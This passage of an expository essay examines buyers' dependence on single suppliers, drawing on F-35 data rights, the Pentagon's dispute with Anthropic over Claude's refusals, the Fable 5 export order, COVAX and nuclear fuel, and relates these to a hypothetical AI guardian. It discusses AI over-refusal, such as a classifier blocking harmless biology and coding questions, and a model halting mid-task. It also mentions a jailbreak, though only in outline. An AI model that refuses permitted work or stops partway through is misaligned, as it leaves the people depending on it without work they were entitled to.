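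These rights are cheapest during the competition. Suppose a bidder would sell them for 50, and without them the government would pay an extra 5 a year for 40 years. An official who skips them saves 50 this year but costs the government 200 in the long run. If the government changes its mind after ten years, the company will want at least 150 for the rights, the extra income it would give up by selling them. Officials skip them anyway, because the money would come out of this year's budget and the savings would go to their successors.

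Frank Kendall, then head of the US Air Force, said in 2023 that failing to secure the F-35's data had been a serious mistake and created "a perpetual monopoly". That year GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the F-35 fleet could fly at least one of its missions only about 55 per cent of the time, against a goal of 85 to 90 per cent. The military wanted to do more of the maintenance itself but lacked technical data, and more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. In 2024 GAO reported that the estimated lifetime cost of keeping the fleet running had risen by 44 per cent in five years, to $1.58 trillion. In 2025 it reported that all 110 aircraft Lockheed delivered the year before had arrived late, by an average of 238 days, and that the company had still earned large performance payments.

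Missing data rights can't explain all of the higher cost and late deliveries. Part of the higher cost came from plans to fly the aircraft for longer. Many deliveries were late because the aircraft's computers were difficult to upgrade, and another manufacturer might have found the work just as hard. But the Pentagon couldn't order F-35s from anyone else while it waited, and it had little reason to expect withholding payments would bring in a better supplier.

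### Spare parts that only one company makes

TransDigm is an American company that buys makers of aircraft parts, especially parts that nobody else produces. In *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc.* (2019), the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal auditor, examined 47 parts that the military had bought under 113 contracts. The auditors obtained the company's costs and treated a profit of up to 15 per cent as reasonable. Only one part met that standard. The military had paid $26.2 million for the other 46, of which the auditors counted $16.1 million as excess profit.

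The officials who signed the contracts had followed the rules. Most of the orders were too small to fall under the law that makes suppliers disclose their costs, and when officials asked for the figures anyway, TransDigm mostly refused. Officials could compare the new price with the previous one, but this was little help when the same sole supplier had set both.

TransDigm refunded the $16.1 million after a congressional hearing. In a second audit, published in December 2021, the inspector general found at least $20.8 million in excess profit on 105 parts. The company rejected the method, arguing that no law limits profit to 15 per cent and that the auditors had left out some of its costs. The auditors did not pick the parts in the first audit at random, so its results don't show what share of all TransDigm's parts were overpriced.

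These sums are tiny by military standards, but the military did not know it was overpaying until auditors saw the company's records. Nobody could easily audit the guardian this way, because working out what a product should cost requires knowing how the guardian made it, and the guardian keeps that secret.

### Does a second supplier save money?

A second source is another supplier qualified to make the same or an equivalent good. The best-known military example is the fighter engine competition of the 1980s. Pratt & Whitney's F100 was the only engine for the American F-15 and F-16 fighters. It stalled in flight and its parts wore out too quickly, and Air Force officers felt the company was in no hurry to fix these problems. From 1979, the government paid General Electric to adapt a bomber engine for fighters, which became the F110. In 1984, the Air Force gave General Electric about three-quarters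 of the next year's order. The two companies then competed every year for their shares, and Pratt & Whitney offered a more durable F100 with better warranties. According to an assessment that GAO later cited, competition cut the engines' lifetime costs by about 21 per cent in its first four years.

General Electric had its own design, so it didn't need Pratt & Whitney's drawings. Having two designs also gave some protection against common-cause failure, since a fault that grounded every aircraft with one engine would probably not affect those with the other. But the government first had to pay to develop a second engine, and savings of this size are not guaranteed.

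In *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (1987), the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao modelled a government that buys a new weapon from its developer and later lets another firm bid for the remaining production. The developer has a head start because its costs fall as it gains experience. Suppose the first unit costs 100 and the cost falls by 10 per cent each time total output doubles. The developer's 64th unit then costs about 53. If a newcomer with no experience bids for one more unit, it must charge at least 100, so the developer can ask for 99 and win. If training lets the newcomer start at 66, the cost of the developer's 16th unit, the developer has to ask for less than 66. A second source can therefore lower the price without winning an order, but only if it gets much of the first supplier's knowledge or develops its own.

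The government in this model also has an older weapon that costs even more than the new one. Under the contracts that are cheapest for it overall, the government sometimes switches back to the old weapon when the developer reports high costs. If it never did, the developer could always claim that its costs were high. The old weapon plays the same role as people's fallback under the guardian.

Splitting production between two firms also adds costs. If each makes half of the units, each gains experience more slowly, and in the example above each firm's latest unit would cost about 11 per cent more than a single firm's. Each firm also needs its own tools and tests. Competition saves money only if it lowers prices by more than these added costs.

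Studies of actual contracts have produced mixed results. Willis Greer and Shu Liao found in 1986 that a second source tended to save money when defence firms had idle factories, but tended to raise costs when they were using more than about 80 per cent of their capacity, because busy firms had little reason to cut their prices. Thomas Lyon's *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (2006) found overall savings in American missile contracts. Such savings are hard to measure because nobody can observe what a sole supplier would have charged for the same weapon, and officials may choose a second source mainly where they already expect it to save money.

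Experts disagreed just as much about a second engine for the F-35. GAO estimated in 2007 that savings of 10 to 12 per cent would repay the cost of developing it, and thought past competitions made savings of that size plausible. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, calculated that savings on purchases alone would have to reach about 40 per cent to repay it. The Pentagon cancelled the second engine in 2011, so every F-35 has a Pratt & Whitney engine.

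All these studies examine whether a second supplier pays for itself in ordinary years. A buyer may want one even if it costs more, just as people buy fire insurance that costs more than the average loss. A second supplier is more valuable when a stoppage would do more harm, and the Pentagon's leaders came to this view in 2026, when they fell out with their main AI supplier.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

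Claude is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, made by the American company Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

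OpenAI, Google and xAI received similar contracts, but Claude was the first to reach the Pentagon's classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says it was the only large language model publicly known to run there until early 2026. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* reports one other model there, though not one of the most advanced. An official told Defense One that Claude was ahead partly because it was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud computers, which make up the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud.

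Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, became alarmed in January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, a contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic has called this a routine question, but Michael took it as a possible threat to the military's supply, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). He imagined the software refusing to work in the next such operation and leaving soldiers in danger, and he warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had no alternative.

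### The two uses that Anthropic refused

By then, the two sides had been arguing about terms for months. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a complete picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might prove vital to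 national defence, but argued that today's AI is too unreliable to control them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to improve AI's reliability. He also accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

Pentagon officials replied that the law should decide what the military may do with its software, and that a supplier should have no veto. A spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the department wanted mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Michael objected that Anthropic's limits made Claude unpredictable, since it might infer a mission's purpose and stop helping halfway through. He also worried that someone at the company could deliberately corrupt the model.

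At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They are less contradictory if the army depends on Claude, because a supplier's refusal is dangerous to an army that can't manage without it, even when the supplier is honest and has no wish to harm anyone.

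Anthropic did not give in. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth issued a formal decision on March 3. According to the National Law Review, the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on department work.

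### Replacing Claude

People familiar with the systems told Defense One that restoring the same capability could take from three months to more than a year. Changing the model itself was easy, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American. But staff also had to disconnect Claude from each program that used it, rebuild the flow of data, and get security approval for the replacement. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said that people who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes might miss the different mistakes a new model makes.

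OpenAI, a rival supplier, announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the February order. On May 1, the U.S. Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* named eight firms that would deploy AI there: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined later that day, after the first announcement, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the Pentagon presented the use of several companies as a way to avoid lock-in. Michael promised that the military would "never again" rely on one model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*.

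In June, Michael said the move was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. By September 10 he put it at about 90 per cent (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that work on Maven, the Palantir system the military uses to organise its intelligence, had moved to other models months earlier. On October 5, a little over seven months after Trump's order, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

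Several people with knowledge of the work gave a different account of Maven in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. They said that Claude was part of Maven and that the military was still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran. Most of these sources were anonymous, and Michael had an obvious interest in making the change look easy, so it is hard to know who was right. Reports of the deadline also differ, with the BBC giving late August and MeriTalk giving September 29, but the final announcement came after both dates.

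The quality of the replacements is just as hard to judge. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. Another official told Vincent they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But this official attributed the difference to features that the unclassified government platform lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents, and did not say its models were worse.

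Not all of the new suppliers gave the Pentagon unrestricted use of their technology either. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes principles that OpenAI published in July. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts don't allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It isn't clear how this fits with Michael's statement that the new suppliers accept all lawful uses. If OpenAI enforces its limits, the Pentagon has replaced one company with another that refuses much the same things. Separate suppliers can have the same ethical objections as well as the same technical faults, especially when they recruit from the same small group of researchers.

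### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended one designation in March, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other in April. According to MeriTalk, the appeals judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of courts managing how the military gets vital AI during a war.

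Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in the case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so. The government had first argued that the company could reach into Claude after delivery, but later conceded that it couldn't and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted the company because of Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin noted that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, and concluded that they had punished it for its opinions. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

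On September 25, the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The law in this case covers anyone who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this wording required no bad motive, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would fail to engage when needed. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's opinions.

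Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop hostile sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor would have to accept the government's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. The National Law Review concludes more broadly that a software company might now count as a supply chain risk if it can cut off customers who don't pay, or if it sends out updates.

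The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but the judges also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. The appeals court pointed to restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model, which had stopped it from doing some things that government users asked for. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can shape a model's behaviour before delivery even if it can't interfere afterwards. Users who can't examine the model closely enough may not discover that it will refuse a request until it does.

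On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Michael said in a television interview that Anthropic was still a risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He argued that many military contractors develop weapons, so a model they can't use for that purpose weakens the supply chain.

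### What humanity would lack

The Pentagon had rival suppliers, money and legal force, and it still needed about seven months to replace one product. The rivals probably helped it most. OpenAI could sign a contract within hours because it had already built a capable model for other customers. Money helped only because there was another product to buy. Neither of Hegseth's legal threats persuaded Anthropic to drop its two limits. If no other company had been able to replace Claude, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, try to compel Anthropic in court, or do without Claude.

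People under a guardian would be in that position permanently. The guardian would forbid rivals, so people could not attract a replacement by offering money. It might obey laws if its designers had built it to, but no court could force it to.

Anthropic also gave the military unusual help in switching suppliers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company offered to keep providing Claude at a nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the switch took. The military kept using Claude during the war with Iran while it prepared the alternatives. People would have no such overlap if the guardian broke down or decided to stop supplying them immediately.

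The dependence was also recent and fairly shallow. Claude had been on the classified networks for little more than a year, and Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to weapons. Many of the analysts who had sorted intelligence without Claude were presumably still on the job, whereas people under a guardian would eventually have no one left who had worked without one.

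Some readers will be glad that Anthropic had this leverage, because they want somebody to refuse to help a government spy on its citizens. An aligned guardian might refuse such requests more reliably than any company, and a government with no other supplier could not get around the refusal. This is an advantage when the provider has good judgement, but a mistaken refusal would be just as hard to get around. Judges and journalists could examine Anthropic's reasons because they understood roughly what surveillance and autonomous weapons involve, but nobody could check a guardian's refusal if it rested on secret science.

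## Who could withhold the goods, and what happened when suppliers did?

Anthropic refused two uses of Claude because it thought them wrong or unsafe. Suppliers also withhold goods for other reasons, most of which involve no wish to harm the customer. A refusal has one advantage over a breakdown, which is that the factories still work, so deliveries can resume as soon as someone changes their mind. But a supplier can aim a refusal at a single country, company or person, while a breakdown rarely affects only one.

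### Five reasons to stop a delivery

The motive people usually fear is coercion, in which a supplier stops delivering, or threatens to, in order to get something from the customer. In April 2022 the Russian company Gazprom cut off gas to Poland and Bulgaria after they refused to pay in roubles. A guardian would do this only if it, or whoever directed it, wanted something that people would not give freely.

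A provider may also judge that its goods are too dangerous to hand over. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new AI model Mythos from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos first went to 12 American technology and financial firms, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. A guardian would make such judgements all the time, since its job is to protect people from dangerous technology.

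Sometimes a third party, such as a government, forbids a willing supplier to serve a customer. That spring, the American government asked Anthropic to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly complied. If a guardian answered to an international institution, that institution could give it similar orders.

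A supplier may also be unwilling to sell to a competitor, or to a customer that a competitor has just bought. The guardian would have no commercial competitors, but its duty to suppress rival AI systems would give it a similar motive. It might refuse computer chips, precision tools or large amounts of electricity to a city where it suspected somebody of building another superintelligence. Everyone in the city would then go without them, even if only one laboratory was involved.

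Finally, a supplier can withhold goods by mistake. It may confuse a harmless order with a dangerous one, or act on a report that turns out to be wrong.

Of the five reasons for an interruption, only coercion requires a hostile provider. Suppose each of the other four has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of interrupting an essential supply in any year. The chance of at least one interruption is then about 2 per cent a year and 87 per cent over a century, even if the provider never tries to coerce anyone. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a provider's good intentions would not guarantee supply.

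### The order against Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, and three days later nobody outside the company could use either. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The next day the government demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department sent a formal order.

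The order was an export control, a rule that usually covers things like weapons parts and advanced machinery. It required Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because the government treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier AI model.

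CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a shutdown for the general public. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Users lost access by about ten that evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Anthropic wrote that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the danger. Officials instead gave their reasons to journalists and on social media. One told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had raised national security fears (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused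 to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported concern about Chinese access as a further reason, but Anthropic told reporters that the White House had never raised the issue with it.

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said the jailbreak was essentially a request for the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that this had exposed only minor, known weaknesses. It also argued that probably no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

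Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about a hundred cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban because it took a useful tool from the people who protect computer systems. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked only what any defender would ask, though she had received the report from Anthropic. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access.

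Anthropic's best evidence came from running the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with access to the models could repeat them. People who depended on a single guardian could not check in this way whether it had withdrawn a product over a trivial danger, because they would have no second guardian to compare it with.

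### What users lost, and what they got back

When Fable disappeared, sessions in progress ended in errors, according to Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). New sessions ran on an older model, and software that sent requests directly to Fable stopped getting answers. Companies that had built Fable into their products had to find and redirect every connection.

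The cutoff also alarmed foreign governments. According to CXM (2026), Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, wrote that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. The European Union had gained access to Mythos only that month. It responded to the cutoff by calling for more technological independence, according to Infostart's *Nemzetbiztonsági veszélyt jelent egy népszerű AI* (2026).

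The practical damage was probably small. Every other Claude model stayed available, including the previous flagship, Opus 4.8, and so did competitors' models. Fable had been out for only three days, so few people can have come to rely on it. Most users just had to use the next-best model for less than three weeks.

The government eased its controls in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, which also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. S&P Global describes this as a partial reversal, and Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for some of its partners.

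In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, pay for joint security research and help write a common industry standard.

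Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that Fable now refused basic questions about biology and was worse at coding. These complaints aren't measurements, but a cautious filter will usually stop far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. If 100 requests in a million are dangerous, a filter that blocks 99 per cent of them and 2 per cent of the rest will stop 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. A guardian would judge each request much better than today's classifiers, but it would also be guarding against far worse disasters, which would be a reason to accept more false alarms.

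The way people buy AI helps explain why the cutoff took only hours. Reddie notes that models like Fable stay on computers in the United States, and customers abroad use them without possessing them. If a government bans the export of drills, people who already own one can keep drilling. Similarly, under products-only supply, people could still use the pills they had after an order to stop deliveries. But a service that the guardian ran from a distance, such as surgery by remote-controlled robots, would end at once.

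A superintelligence would have less trouble with nationality than Anthropic did, because it could probably work out who each customer was. An order against one group would not have to affect everyone. That would spare many people but remove an incentive for restraint. Lutnick's order inconvenienced Americans as well as foreigners, so Americans had their own reasons to complain. If a guardian could cut off only one nationality, everybody else would have little reason to object.

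Having competing suppliers doesn't always help when a government orders the goods withheld, because the same government may control several of them. While Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable, the US government asked OpenAI to限 its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, and OpenAI did so, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

### When a rival buys the customer

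Two months later, OpenAI itself decided to cut off a customer. Cursor is a program that helps people write software and lets them choose between AI models from different companies. In August 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, became Cursor's owner. On August 28, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and provide no new models in the meantime.

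OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives distrust as the reason for cancelling its contract with Cursor. It says that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company violated OpenAI's terms of service. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, about eleven weeks.

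IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the decision as a competitive move that would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Musk had also lost a lawsuit against OpenAI earlier that year. Distrust and rivalry are hard to separate here, because a company has more to fear from a broken contract when the other side is a competitor. A guardian that refused chips to a suspicious laboratory could likewise be protecting both the public and its own position.

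The cutoff never happened. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on November 12 and announced a new agreement on December 2 that included its latest models. By then, SpaceX had changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections but did not describe them. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a guess by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public.

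Cursor's users would have managed even if OpenAI had not come back. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explained at the time that developers could switch to Claude, or buy access from OpenAI directly and connect it to Cursor for some tasks. If TechCrunch's guess is right, OpenAI came back partly because refusing a customer costs a company money, a reason to reconsider that a self-sufficient guardian would not have.

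### The vaccines that stayed in India

Users of Fable and Cursor had close substitutes, but many people who relied on COVAX in 2021 did not. COVAX was an international programme to buy Covid-19 vaccines and share them fairly, especially with poorer countries. Its goal was to deliver two billion doses by the end of that year. Much of its early supply was to come from the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, which made the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. In February 2021 UNICEF, which bought vaccines for the programme, announced an agreement with Serum for up to 1.1 billion doses of two vaccines.

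Relying on Serum was a sensible choice at the time. It had huge factories and charged about $3 a dose, and richer countries had already reserved most of what other manufacturers could make. The first COVAX shipment, 600,000 doses from Serum, reached Ghana on February 24.

A month later, infections in India were rising fast, and the government kept nearly all of Serum's output at home. COVAX had received 28 million doses from Serum by then. It had expected another 40 million in March and up to 50 million in April, but most of these never left India. In May, UNICEF's director, Henrietta Fore, said that COVAX was about to deliver its 65 millionth dose when it should have been delivering at least its 170 millionth. She expected the shortfall to reach 190 million by the end of June. Serum did not resume shipments to COVAX until late November.

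Countries that had given people a first dose ran short of second doses. Kenya lengthened the gap between doses from eight weeks to twelve. Health workers and old people in many African countries were still unprotected when the Delta variant spread that summer. COVAX signed contracts with two Chinese manufacturers in July and received large donations from the United States and Europe, but it delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022, by which time it had hoped to deliver two billion.

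Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries during the first year of vaccination if each country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 per cent of its people. The export halt caused only part of this shortfall. COVAX also raised much of its money late, rich countries bought more doses than they needed, American controls delayed some of Serum's raw materials, and some governments struggled to distribute the doses they had.

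Nobody involved was hostile to the people who went without. Serum wanted to export, and the Indian government was facing more than 400,000 reported infections a day in early May, with hospitals running out of oxygen. Most governments would probably have done the same. If a guardian answered to the leaders of one country or a group of countries, those leaders would face the same pressure whenever the goods ran short. A guardian that weighed everyone's interests equally might share out a scarce vaccine better than any government did in 2021, but only if nobody could order it to put their own citizens first.

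COVAX also shows that other suppliers are little help if they have already sold everything. Dozens of companies were making Covid vaccines or trying to, but a country that lost its Serum doses in March could not buy replacements in April. Most poorer countries could not make their own either, because they had no factory able to produce the vaccine, and building one would have taken longer than the halt lasted.

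### Selling nuclear fuel without the means to make it

Serum held a licence and had learned how to make the vaccine. Sellers of nuclear fuel are more secretive, and their supply has been close to products-only for over half a century. Most power reactors need uranium in which 3 to 5 per cent of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. Raising this share, called enrichment, usually takes thousands of centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier atoms in a uranium gas outwards. The same machines can raise the share to about 90 per cent, which is suitable for a bomb.

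Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Turning natural uranium into one kilogram enriched to 90 per cent uranium-235 takes about 193 units, assuming that the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. About 143 of these, or three-quarters, are needed to reach 4 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel. A country with a plant for making reactor fuel could therefore get to weapons-grade uranium quickly, while a country that only buys finished fuel would still need the plant. This is why suppliers would much rather sell the fuel than the centrifuges.

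Suppliers sometimes deliver centrifuges as sealed "black boxes". Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, and its French competitor Orano jointly own a firm that makes centrifuges. France's enrichment plant, which opened in 2011, uses them on these terms. Its operators can run the plant and sell the uranium, but they don't learn how the machines are built. A similar arrangement could let people operate the guardian's machines without knowing what is inside.

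Keeping the design secret has been harder. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch firm that worked for Urenco, copied centrifuge designs and took them home to Pakistan. He used them in its weapons programme and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China bought centrifuges from Russia in the 1990s and eventually developed its own. A guardian would have no employees to steal its designs, but it would have to stop anyone from developing their own versions of the technology it supplied, as China did.

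### Two broken supply agreements

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. In return, India promised to use only American fuel there. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a different reactor that Canada had provided. Four years later Congress barred exports of nuclear fuel to countries that didn't allow international inspection of all their nuclear plants, and India refused such inspections.

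President Carter approved two last shipments of fuel for India's Tarapur reactors in 1980, against the advice of his nuclear regulator. The House of Representatives voted to stop them, but the Senate let them go ahead by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the American and Indian governments agreed that France would take over the supply. China and Russia later sold fuel for Tarapur, and Indian engineers developed a partial substitute containing plutonium.

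Americans and Indians still disagree about who broke the agreement. Indians argued that the United States had signed a thirty-year contract and then changed the conditions. Americans answered that no one could expect them to keep selling uranium to a country that had just tested a bomb. Both arguments are reasonable. A contract with a guardian could fail in the same way if the guardian learned something alarming in year fifteen.

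Iran's experience was worse, because it paid in advance. In the 1970s the Shah lent more than a billion dollars to Eurodif, a company building a large uranium enrichment plant in France, and bought an indirect stake that entitled Iran to a tenth of the plant's output. After the revolution of 1979, the new government abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear programme and demanded its money back. It later changed its mind and asked for uranium, but France refused. The two countries settled the financial dispute in 1991. Iran kept its shares but never received enriched uranium from the plant.

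Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif to explain why their country must enrich its own uranium. The history supports their argument only in part, since Iran had cancelled first. Iran also kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what its power reactor needs. Eurodif may have been a real grievance, a convenient excuse, or both. Either way, people can now cite it against any proposal that a country should trust foreign suppliers.

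### A bank for uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear plants, set up a fuel bank partly to answer such fears. The bank is at a metal factory in Oskemen, eastern Kazakhstan, and received its first uranium in 2019. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor, which could power a big city for three years. The bank cost about $150 million. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, gave a third of this with money from the investor Warren Buffett. Most of the rest came from the United States, the European Union and a few other governments.

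A country can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't get fuel on the market or from another government. It must also accept IAEA inspections of all its nuclear activities, the agency must have found no unresolved problems, and the country must pay the market price in advance. It does not have to promise never to enrich uranium itself.

These rules would help a country whose supplier had cut it off for political reasons. They would not have helped India in 1980, because it refused full inspections, and they probably would not have helped Iran. The rules are strict so that the bank does not supply a weapons programme, but countries in serious disputes over inspections, which are among the most likely to lose their suppliers, may therefore be unable to use it. The bank also stores uranium in the form that comes out of an enrichment plant, so someone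 else must still make it into fuel rods that fit a particular reactor.

No country bought anything from the bank in its first five years. That could mean the bank was unnecessary, or that its existence discouraged suppliers from stopping deliveries. Nobody can tell which, because the ordinary market had been reliable enough.

### Why some countries accepted and others refused

Most countries with nuclear power buy at least some of their enrichment abroad, usually because a plant of their own would be expensive and serve only a few reactors. The United Arab Emirates went further in 2009, giving up the right to enrich uranium on its territory in a nuclear agreement with the United States. This gave it easier access to foreign technology and reassured its neighbours. In 2012 it bought fuel services from six suppliers, so giving up enrichment did not make it dependent on any one of them.

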